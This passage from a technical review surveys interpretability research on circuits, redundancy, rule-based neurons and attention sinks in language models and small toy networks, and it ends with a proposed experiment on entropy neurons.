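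Transfer that works in only one direction is harder to interpret. A circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two failed on three, perhaps because the longer problem needs extra steps. In the box task, a circuit for recalling the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. Transfer weakened gradually as the positions got farther apart, which looks more like a shifting mixture of components than a switch between two separate mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, cited by Rai and colleagues, found three interacting mechanisms for this kind of task.

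Rai and colleagues also tried to decide which prompts belong together by grouping them automatically according to which connections mattered for each one. This worked only in the clearest cases. It largely separated the variants in all seven pairs with no transfer, but for the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

### Arithmetic in symbols, words and code

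Models can also solve a problem in one format and fail on the same problem in another. Llama-3-8B correctly answered 97% of a set of multiplications when they were written as Python code, 75% when they were written in symbols and 65% when they were written as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether the model uses different neurons for each format or uses the same neurons less successfully in some formats.

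They ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards separately for each of the three formats, using only problems the model had solved, and selected those that ranked highly in all three. When this shared set was large enough, mean-ablating all the other neurons in these layers only slightly reduced performance on addition and subtraction. Ablating the shared neurons reduced performance far more than ablating random ones. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the result applies to the late computation and not to how the model reads each format.

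Naganna and colleagues then took problems the model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from the state of the shared neurons, not from separate circuits.

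The repair shows that activity from one format can produce the right answer in another, but it doesn't identify what caused the failure. The successful run had solved the same problem, so its late neurons would be promoting the right answer. Copying their activity could correct the output even if the fault lay in an earlier layer, for instance if attention heads had failed to deliver the right numbers.

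The shared neurons may not do exactly the same job in every format. On average, only 30.6% of them had the same heuristic labels in all three formats, ranging from 20% for multiplication to 54% for addition. The labels still agreed much more than they would by chance, and some of the disagreement may come from the imprecise labelling method.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, included failures from the start. They gave 13 models 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in number words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest importance scores and measured their overlap with the set for digits.

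| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each set are also in the other, far more than the 1% expected by chance. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the correlation in Italian was not statistically significant.

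The same pattern held for individual problems. In English, 12 of the 13 models relied significantly more on the digit neurons for problems they solved than for those they got wrong. Failure was easier to predict than success, because a model almost always failed when it hardly used these neurons, but when it did use them it was only more likely to succeed and could still fail for other reasons.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the model's output predicted correctness about as well as the circuit measure in English (accounting for 11.9% of the variation, against 11.0%) and much better in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain why overlap predicts success, and that finding that two formats use the same neurons doesn't show what those neurons compute.

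### Shared heads at different strengths

Models also use some shared and some separate parts to process instructions and examples. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at finding antonyms can vary by a factor of four depending on the prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues (*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, 2026) looked for attention heads whose output, when converted into words, describes the task. One such head produces words for "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of countries and their capitals.

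On average across 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. The test for including a head was lenient, because a word describing the task had to be among its ten strongest on just 10% of prompts. Better evidence is that copying the heads' average activity into prompts that did not specify a task, such as "Japan:", raised accuracy by a similar amount whether the activity came from instructions or examples. Activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

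Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly. When Yang and colleagues strengthened the heads' activity on prompts that had failed, some answers became correct. Other failures seem to involve a competing response. For example, when asked which company makes the Bluesmobile, the model sometimes named *The Blues Brothers*, the film in which the car appears, instead of Dodge.

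Earlier studies cited by Yang and colleagues found other heads that represent the task, but these are mostly different for instructions and examples. Changing the prompt can therefore change both how strongly a model uses the shared heads and which other heads it uses. Yang and colleagues could recover 10% to 90% of task performance with the shared heads, which is consistent with both effects.

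## Producing redundancy and heuristics in small networks

Language models have spare components, and they answer some questions by combining many simple rules. Small networks trained on a single exactly defined task can develop both properties, so neither requires a large model or natural text. Some of these networks are small enough for researchers to test every possible circuit, which no one can do in a language model.

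### Addition networks that keep gaining frequencies

The addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five of its 56 possible frequencies. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53, which allows 26 frequencies. The transformers could answer unseen sums after about 800 passes through the training data, but Schiffman kept training them to 20,000 passes with weight decay still on.

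At intervals, Schiffman ranked the directions in each network's activations by how much they varied with the input and affected the output. Schiffman then counted how many top-ranked directions were enough for normal accuracy when only those were kept, and how many had to be removed before accuracy fell to about chance. If a network does the same computation several times, the second number is larger, because any remaining copy can still produce the answer.

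After 2,000 passes, ten directions were enough, but reducing accuracy to chance required removing 18. With more training, the number that was enough stayed stable, while the number that had to be removed kept rising. The core, roughly the set of directions that passes both tests, grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of frequencies approached 26, which is consistent with that size because each frequency needs two dimensions, one for a cosine and one for a sine.

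Schiffman also copied each network after 900 passes and switched off weight decay in the copy. In the copies, the cores stayed compact and the number of frequencies stopped growing. This is surprising because weight decay had simplified the original addition network.

### Why small weights favour many frequencies

Let αₖ be the amount of frequency k that a network uses. One unit of that frequency raises the right answer above the answer next to it by the contrast

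ψₖ = 1 − cos(2πk/p)

where p is the modulus. Once the network answers correctly, the loss is almost zero and weight decay dominates training. Schiffman therefore models the rest of training as a search for the smallest weights that preserve a fixed margin, set here to 1:

minimise α₁² + α₂² + … subject to α₁ψ₁ + α₂ψ₂ + … = 1

Adding a small amount ε of an unused frequency adds only ε² to the penalty but εψ to the margin, so the network can reduce its other frequencies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the penalty is smallest when each αₖ is proportional to ψₖ, and it then equals 1/(ψ₁² + ψ₂² + …). Every contrast ψₖ is positive, so this solution uses every frequency.

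With p = 5, the two frequencies have contrasts of 0.69 and 1.81. Using only the second reaches the margin with a penalty of 1/1.81² = 0.306, while using both lowers the penalty to 1/(0.69² + 1.81²) = 0.267. The reduction grows with the modulus. For p = 53, the penalty is 0.025 with all 26 frequencies, compared with 0.250 for the best single one.

This margin is over the neighbouring wrong answer only. Modulo 5, the other wrong answers are two steps away, and the contrasts are reversed for them. The first two rows below are the solutions just described, and the last two are solutions that also have a lead of 1 over the more distant answers.

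| Amount of frequency 1 | Amount of frequency 2 | Cost | Lead over answers one step away | Lead over answers two steps away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.306 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.267 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.45 | 2.094 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When every wrong answer counts, a single frequency needs more than six times as much weight as both together. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved a general result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their input. Any such network with the largest possible margin for the size of its weights uses every frequency.

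Their theorem, however, uses an unusual measure of weight size. Each neuron's output is a product of three weights, so doubling all three multiplies the output by eight but the squared weights by only four. One strong neuron can therefore produce the same output as several weak ones with a smaller sum of squared weights, so ordinary weight decay works against spreading. The theorem's measure removes this advantage, and Schiffman excludes it by treating the squared weights as the sum of the αₖ². In a real network, the pressure to spread competes with weight decay's preference for a single strong neuron.

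A network also needs only a few frequencies to get most of the benefit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) derives that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and notes that networks can still learn solutions with a single frequency.

It is therefore uncertain whether weight decay alone causes the growth. Nanda and colleagues used equally strong weight decay without dropout, and their network kept only five frequencies. Schiffman used dropout throughout, including in the copies without weight decay, so dropout alone wasn't enough to cause the growth in those networks. But it may have been necessary alongside weight decay. Training the same networks with weight decay and no dropout would settle this.

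Redundancy may also help networks generalise sooner. On Schiffman's fitted curve, the delay between memorising and generalising falls from more than 4,000 steps at modulus 31 to about 900 at modulus 101. A larger modulus provides more training examples as well as more frequencies, so Schiffman gave networks extra examples at modulus 31, either by training them on several separate copies of the task or by giving each number several names. The delay stayed close to the curve's prediction for modulus 31, which suggests that the number of available frequencies matters more than the number of examples.

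Schiffman found a similar gap on the IOI task in six pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Between 6 and 51 dimensions were enough to carry the choice of name, but the smallest core whose removal also brought that choice close to chance had between 16 and 143 dimensions. Schiffman suggests that continued training under weight decay may also cause the gap in these models, but did not test this.

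### Spare copies are not self-repair

Suppose five frequencies each give the right answer a lead of 2 logits, for a total of 10. If two are deleted, redundancy keeps the answer right, because the other three still contribute 2 logits each, a lead of 6. In self-repair, the other three would change their contributions, for example from 2 to 3 logits each. Accuracy is perfect in both cases, so it does not distinguish redundancy from self-repair.

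Schiffman's results show only redundancy. In the one-layer network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the neurons work in parallel and no LayerNorm follows them, so no neuron can respond to the loss of another. The second layer of Schiffman's networks could respond to damage in the first, but Schiffman did not measure whether it does, and there seems to be no published test of this in any addition network.

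Such a test could start by replacing the output of the first-layer neurons for one frequency with their output on a different sum. Researchers would then measure how each second-layer component's direct effect changes. Components that process the damaged frequency should contribute less, so the evidence would come from those that process other frequencies. If their direct effects stay the same, they are independent copies, and if the effects rise, the network repairs itself.

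The next step would be to vary the damage gradually, as Ahmad and colleagues did in language models. As the damage increased, an independent copy's response would stay constant. The response of a component that was already opposing or standing in for the damaged one would change steadily, and that of a dormant backup would stay constant and then jump. An addition network modulo 53 has only 2,809 possible inputs, so researchers could plot the response for each one instead of an average that might hide a jump.

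The growth score from *Conditional Co-Ablation* would also work with some precautions, including measuring logits instead of accuracy. Deleting a copy lowers accuracy only if the others are already gone, so even a passive copy would seem to become more important once they are deleted. In logits, the contributions of independent copies add up, so each copy's effect is the same whether or not the others are present, and its growth is zero.

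The other precaution is to weight all answers equally instead of by their probability. A trained addition network gives almost all its probability to one answer, so the original, weighted score would have almost nothing to measure. In GPT-2 small, an unweighted version of the score was only slightly worse at identifying the backup heads, with a ROC-AUC of 0.905.

### Many circuits in one tiny network

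A small network can also contain many circuits that pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues then tried to describe the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.25 counts as "true", but AND if the threshold is 0.75. This ambiguity arises easily with XOR because it has only four possible inputs and many equivalent formulas. They counted 56 formulas with three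 levels of gates.

For networks trained on one gate, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. The median fell as networks had to learn more gates at once, up to about four gates. Language models are much wider than these networks but also have far more to learn, so the experiment doesn't predict how many circuits one would find for a given behaviour.

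The 85 circuits can share most of their parts, and adding a harmless connection to a working circuit may produce another one that counts separately, so they are not 85 spare copies. Each circuit worked with everything else removed, which shows that it is sufficient but not that the intact network depends on it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this test can't identify a unique explanation than that the network has many mechanisms.

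### Local rules in a game-playing network

OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello. It is far larger than the addition networks, but like them it has one exactly defined task, which is to predict the legal next moves. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs is trapped between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

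Research in 2024 found that many of the network's neurons follow local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that is active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not on whose discs are there, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

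Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs that have just changed colour. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

The network still predicted legal moves accurately after these neurons were replaced with the trees' predictions, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the neurons were fixed at their average activations. The heuristics found in language-model arithmetic have not yet passed this kind of replacement test.

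They also tested individual rules. For each square, they ablated the neurons whose rules matched one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal. The move's logit fell by an average of 1.61 when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.72 when a different pattern did. Outside the centre of the board, the average falls were 1.85 and 0.68, but the move still kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases, so the network must have other ways to recognise that the move is legal.

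Longer rules may account for some of what the trees miss. Trapping three discs involves five conditions (one empty square, three opposing discs and one of the player's own), too many to check with four questions. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that trees fitted to single neurons can't capture computations spread over many neurons, or a separate mechanism other researchers have found for tracking colour changes over several moves.

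Two features of the game favour many rules. First, a move is legal if any one of many local patterns is present, so a complete list of patterns is a correct algorithm. Second, working out the board is harder because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it can't replay the game one move at a time. That favours shortcuts like the rule for A4.

The network also makes more mistakes as the game goes on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. An incomplete set of rules could explain this, but the paper did not test the cause. It also cites a study in which a version trained on championship games produced mostly invalid games after researchers replaced even a small fraction of the moves with other legal ones. What the network learns therefore depends on the training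 games as well as on the rules of Othello.

### An early shortcut in bracket matching

Sometimes several rules fit the training data equally well. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid training sequence was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. The table shows the predictions of both rules and of a cruder one that looks only at the first bracket.

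| Sequence | Kind of input | Counting | Nesting | First bracket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (()()) | familiar | valid | valid | valid |
| (()((( | familiar | invalid | invalid | valid |
| )))()) | familiar | invalid | invalid | invalid |
|)(() | unfamiliar | valid | invalid | valid |
| ))(()( | unfamiliar | valid | invalid | invalid |

All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences, so none of them relied on the first bracket alone for those. But on unfamiliar sequences, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay followed the first-bracket rule. Li and colleagues suggest that this rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar sequences but not on unfamiliar ones. As evidence, they report that other one-layer networks seemed to follow the rule before they settled on counting.

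A simpler description fits the final behaviour equally well. Suppose a network answers "valid" only when the counts are equal and the first bracket opens. It would be right on every familiar sequence, its answer on unfamiliar ones would depend only on the first bracket, and it would have nothing to suppress. Both descriptions give the same answer for every row of the table, which covers every possible kind of sequence, so only evidence from inside the networks could distinguish them. Li and colleagues did not locate a first-bracket circuit.

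With weight decay, all the one-layer networks used counting. Weight decay removed an extra rule in these networks but increased the number of frequencies in Schiffman's addition networks. This may be because another frequency can widen the margin on the training data, whereas checking the first bracket adds little once a network can count.

Li and colleagues also made every attention head attend equally to all earlier positions. This reduced accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. They conjecture that backup circuits preserve accuracy on the familiar sequences. But equal attention gives a network the proportion of opening brackets, which is all it needs for counting, so it could have classified those sequences without backup circuits.

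Some attention heads in the two- and three-layer networks distinguished positions where the nesting had gone wrong from other positions. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar sequences, but removing the attention patterns made networks with one type of head worse at applying the rule and networks with another type better. So even a small network can contain heads that work against the rule it follows, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small.

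## Producing long tails, uncertainty and switching in small networks

Every input to the addition network was equally common, required the same computation and had one certain answer. Small networks trained on inputs that vary in frequency and in the computation they require develop rough counterparts of rare skills and of mechanisms that switch with the prompt. Uncertain answers are just as easy to include in the training data, but there seems to be no published test of whether they produce entropy neurons in a small network.

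### Five hundred parity tasks

The parity of a group of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on 500 parity tasks at once. Each input has 100 random bits and a label that specifies the task, and each task is to compute the parity of its own fixed set of three bits. The probability of the ith most common task is proportional to i^(−1.4), so the most common one makes up about a third of the inputs and the rarest about one in 17,000.

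The loss on each task stays flat for a while and then drops suddenly. It generally drops first on common tasks, and the average loss over all tasks falls smoothly. According to *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), the loss on each task drops sharply whether researchers increase the number of parameters, the amount of data or the training time.

Simple arithmetic explains why the average loss falls smoothly. The loss is 1 bit when the network guesses a parity and almost zero when it knows it, so the average loss in bits is about the share of inputs that belong to unlearned tasks. Learning the ten most common tasks lowers it from 1 to about 0.265, and learning the next 90 lowers it to about 0.065. The hundredth task accounts for only 0.0005 bits, so the sudden drop in its loss is invisible in the average. With an unlimited supply of tasks, the average loss after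 learning n of them would be roughly proportional to n^(−0.4), a power law like those that describe how language models improve with size.

Frequency doesn't fully determine when a network learns a task. A task that was ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn, not ten times as Michaud and colleagues expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) repeated the experiment with different settings of Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights. No setting matched the predicted exponents exactly, and the best-performing ones mostly fell between this theory's predictions and those of a rival. The optimiser's settings therefore affect how quickly a network learns rarer tasks.

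### What the parity tasks leave out

The task itself partly causes the sudden drops. Knowing two of the three bits gives no information about their parity, so a network can't improve by learning part of the rule. Each input also depends on only one subtask. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of dropping once. They suggest that most tokens draw on several skills, but acknowledge that what language models learn may not come in separate units.

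When a rare parity task's label is on, the answer depends entirely on that task, whereas many features in a language model have little effect even when active. The experiment also doesn't show whether uneven frequencies produce a long tail of small contributions within one behaviour, like the tail of connections in the IOI task, because Michaud and colleagues did not measure how many connections each parity task needs.

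The largest omission is the problem of identifying the tasks, because the researchers wrote the list themselves and gave the network a label for each task. No one has such a list for a language model. To test whether they could recover the list from a trained network, Michaud and colleagues ignored the labels and grouped 10,000 inputs by their gradients, meaning the changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on each input. Inputs from the same task tended to have similar gradients, but the group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4, which makes the tail look heavier than it is.

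The same method gave an exponent of about −1.24 for the smallest Pythia model, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. The theory predicts −1.08, so the result only weakly supports it. A toy setup closer to natural text would leave out the labels and let several tasks contribute to each answer.

### Copying after one cue and recalling after another

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks instead of 500 to check their circuit-finding method. Each prompt contains a cue, six different random tokens and a query that repeats one of the six. After one cue, the network should find the query's earlier appearance and output the token that followed it. After the other, it should ignore the six tokens and output the query's partner in a fixed table of 512 entries, which it has to memorise during training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different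 answers.

They trained ten four-layer networks from different random weights, and seven learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. They then replaced the output of every attention head after the first layer with its average, and separately did the same for the MLP blocks. The table shows one network's accuracy.

| Components ablated after the first layer | Copying | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
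| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention heads | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| MLP blocks | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Six of the seven networks showed this separation. In the seventh, recall also relied on attention, so even two rules this different don't always end up in different kinds of component. In the six, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. In Pythia, by contrast, the same method found interchangeable circuits for common and rare words.

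A second task and a cue are thus enough to make a small network switch mechanisms. The ablations don't show how the cue selects the mechanism. Both mechanisms might run on every prompt, with the cue determining which one reaches the output, or the cue might prevent one from running. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the unused mechanism's answer is still present in the network's activity.

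The toy case is also much more clear-cut than those in language models, where no single token indicates which mechanism is in use and circuits often transfer in one direction but not the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their control doesn't show whether the method would detect mechanisms that compete naturally in a pretrained model.

### Attention heads that idle on the first token

A simpler kind of switching occurs when an attention head is active on some inputs and does almost nothing on others. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they can't all be zero. In language models, many heads instead put most of their weight on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. The vector a head copies from this token is usually very small, so the head adds little to the residual stream.

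*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) reproduced this in a transformer with one layer and one head. Its vocabulary has 64 characters, plus a token that marks the start of each sequence. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare's text. After "t", "e" or a space, the sequence instead repeats the character before it. For example, "a" always follows "at".

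The MLP learned the random transitions and the head learned the copying. The head attended to the previous character on the three trigger characters and mostly to the start token on all the others. Removing the head ruined the copying but did not affect the other predictions. Removing the MLP made predictions after non-trigger characters almost random, so the head did not compensate for its loss.

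Guo and colleagues explain the idling with a simplified model. Suppose the head gives the start token a score of α and each of the M other tokens a score of 0. The start token's share of the attention is then

e^α / (e^α + M)

With 20 other tokens, this is 5% when α is 0 and 88% when α is 5. On a non-trigger character, the MLP already supplies the right probabilities, so anything the head copies from the other tokens makes the prediction worse. Training therefore raises α. As the unwanted copying shrinks, the gradient on α shrinks too, roughly in proportion to e^(−2α), so α grows as half the logarithm of the training time, and training ten times as long adds only about 1.15 to it.

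Whatever the head copies from the start token affects all these predictions, so training shrinks that vector until it has almost no effect. A smaller vector makes attending to the start token less harmful, so the growing attention and the shrinking vector reinforce each other. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to 1, with a ReLU, which lets them all be zero. The network still learned both parts of the task within 200 steps, and no sink appeared.

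In Llama 2 7B, they found a head (L16H25) that attends mainly to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on computer code. Setting its output to zero made predictions much worse on code but hardly changed them on Wikipedia. They chose this head because when it idles is easy to describe, and they report that many other heads also idle on some inputs, often under less obvious conditions.

Training checkpoints of OLMo-7B gave further support. In layer 24, attention to the sink tokens rose quickly to between 90% and 100%, while the vectors copied from them shrank. Guo and colleagues consider the comparison inconclusive for the logarithmic growth of α.

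Language models also have an unusually large residual stream at the sink token. On the toy task, this developed in three-layer networks but not in one- or two-layer ones. Training with plain gradient descent instead of Adam eliminated it, although the sinks remained. Idle heads therefore require only softmax and some inputs on which the head is not useful, while the large residual stream also depends on depth and the optimiser.

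### Networks with uncertain answers

Entropy neurons act through the final LayerNorm, and several small networks are nearly suitable for testing for them. The two-layer transformer in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) outputs probabilities for the next state of a sequence, but it has no final LayerNorm, so entropy neurons would have no effect. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) examined how small transformers trained to predict random processes represent the state of the process. These transformers have a final LayerNorm and would be a good place to look for entropy neurons. Guo and colleagues' task also has random answers and could be used if the network had a final LayerNorm.

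The closest precedent for token-frequency neurons is an online post, *finding the uncertainty vector in gpt2 scale transformers*. Its toy model has 20 parameters and learns that some digits are more common than others, but it has no neurons. The post then examines a model about the size of GPT-2 small, trained on web text. One of this model's 768 residual dimensions comes to represent roughly the overall token frequencies, and neurons in the last MLP block write to it. The model has no output bias, a fixed number added to each token's logit. According to the post, such a bias could represent the frequencies directly and so reduce the pressure to develop this dimension.

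### A small experiment for confidence neurons

For a toy network to need neurons that adjust its confidence, uncertainty has to vary from prompt to prompt while the best answer stays the same. Adding random answers to the task isn't enough by itself, because if every answer were equally uncertain, the network could build the right level of confidence into its weights.

The addition network needs only a few changes to provide this. Each prompt would contain the two numbers and two cue tokens, each either X or Y. When the cues match, the training answer is the correct sum modulo 113 with probability 0.9, and otherwise a random number from 0 to 112. When they differ, that probability falls to 0.5. The random answers are drawn afresh at each step, so the network can't memorise them. An MLP is well suited to computing whether the cues match. The network would also have a LayerNorm just before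 the output matrix.

| Cues | Ideal probability of the sum | Ideal lead over each other answer (logits) | Ideal entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match | 0.901 | 6.93 | 0.79 |
| Differ | 0.504 | 4.74 | 3.03 |

The wrong answers are all equally likely, so the ideal change between the two conditions is to multiply every logit by 0.68. An entropy neuron can do exactly this by lengthening the residual stream in directions that the output matrix maps to zero. Alternatively, the neurons that compute the sum could become less active when the cues differ, while some constant vector keeps the stream from shrinking with them.

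To find out which solution the network learns, researchers could use the measurements that Stolfo and colleagues developed. One is the fraction of a neuron's output that lies in the null space,

ρ = |part of w in the null space| / |w|

where w is the neuron's output vector. The others are LogitVar and the share of the neuron's effect that disappears when the LayerNorm scale is frozen. Researchers should not select neurons by the size of their weights, since Tighidet and colleagues found small entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B. They should also apply the measurements to attention heads, which could write to the null space too.

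The decisive test is to copy a candidate neuron's activation from a prompt with matching cues into the same sum with different cues. If the neuron is an entropy neuron, the entropy should fall from about 3.03 towards 0.79 and the top answer should stay the same. Freezing the LayerNorm scale should remove most of this drop.

The experiment needs at least three comparison networks: one without the final LayerNorm, one in which every answer is equally uncertain, and one in which every answer is certain. Each should be trained from scratch several times. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to remove LayerNorm, and found that confidence neurons became less effective even in a control model that kept it.

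| Result | What it would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Entropy neurons appear only with LayerNorm and varying uncertainty | They don't require scale or natural text, and the toy's design explains their absence |
| They also appear when uncertainty is constant or absent | Adjusting confidence between prompts is not necessary for them to develop |
| The network's probabilities are close to ideal, but it has no entropy neurons | Varying uncertainty and LayerNorm aren't sufficient in this setup, and something else in language models may favour them |
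| The probabilities are far from ideal | The network did not learn the task, so the result says nothing about entropy neurons |

Finding entropy neurons in a single small network would show that they don't require scale. A negative result would be less informative, because a deeper network or different weight decay might still produce them.

Token-frequency neurons need another change, such as a third cue that determines whether the random answers come from an even or a skewed distribution. If one number is ten times as common as another in the skewed distribution, its ideal logit is 2.3 higher on prompts with the skewed distribution and equal on the others, provided neither number is the correct sum. Using the skewed distribution on every prompt would not be enough, because the difference between the ideal logits of any two wrong answers would then be the same on every prompt, and a constant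 vector could supply it.

The network should have no output bias. Researchers could then repeat Stolfo and colleagues' search for token-frequency neurons, using the skewed distribution's log frequencies to set the direction. Finding such neurons would show that a small network can develop them when it has a reason to vary how closely it follows the frequencies. If the network learned the skewed distribution without them, researchers could next examine its attention heads, which could copy the frequency direction directly from the third cue.
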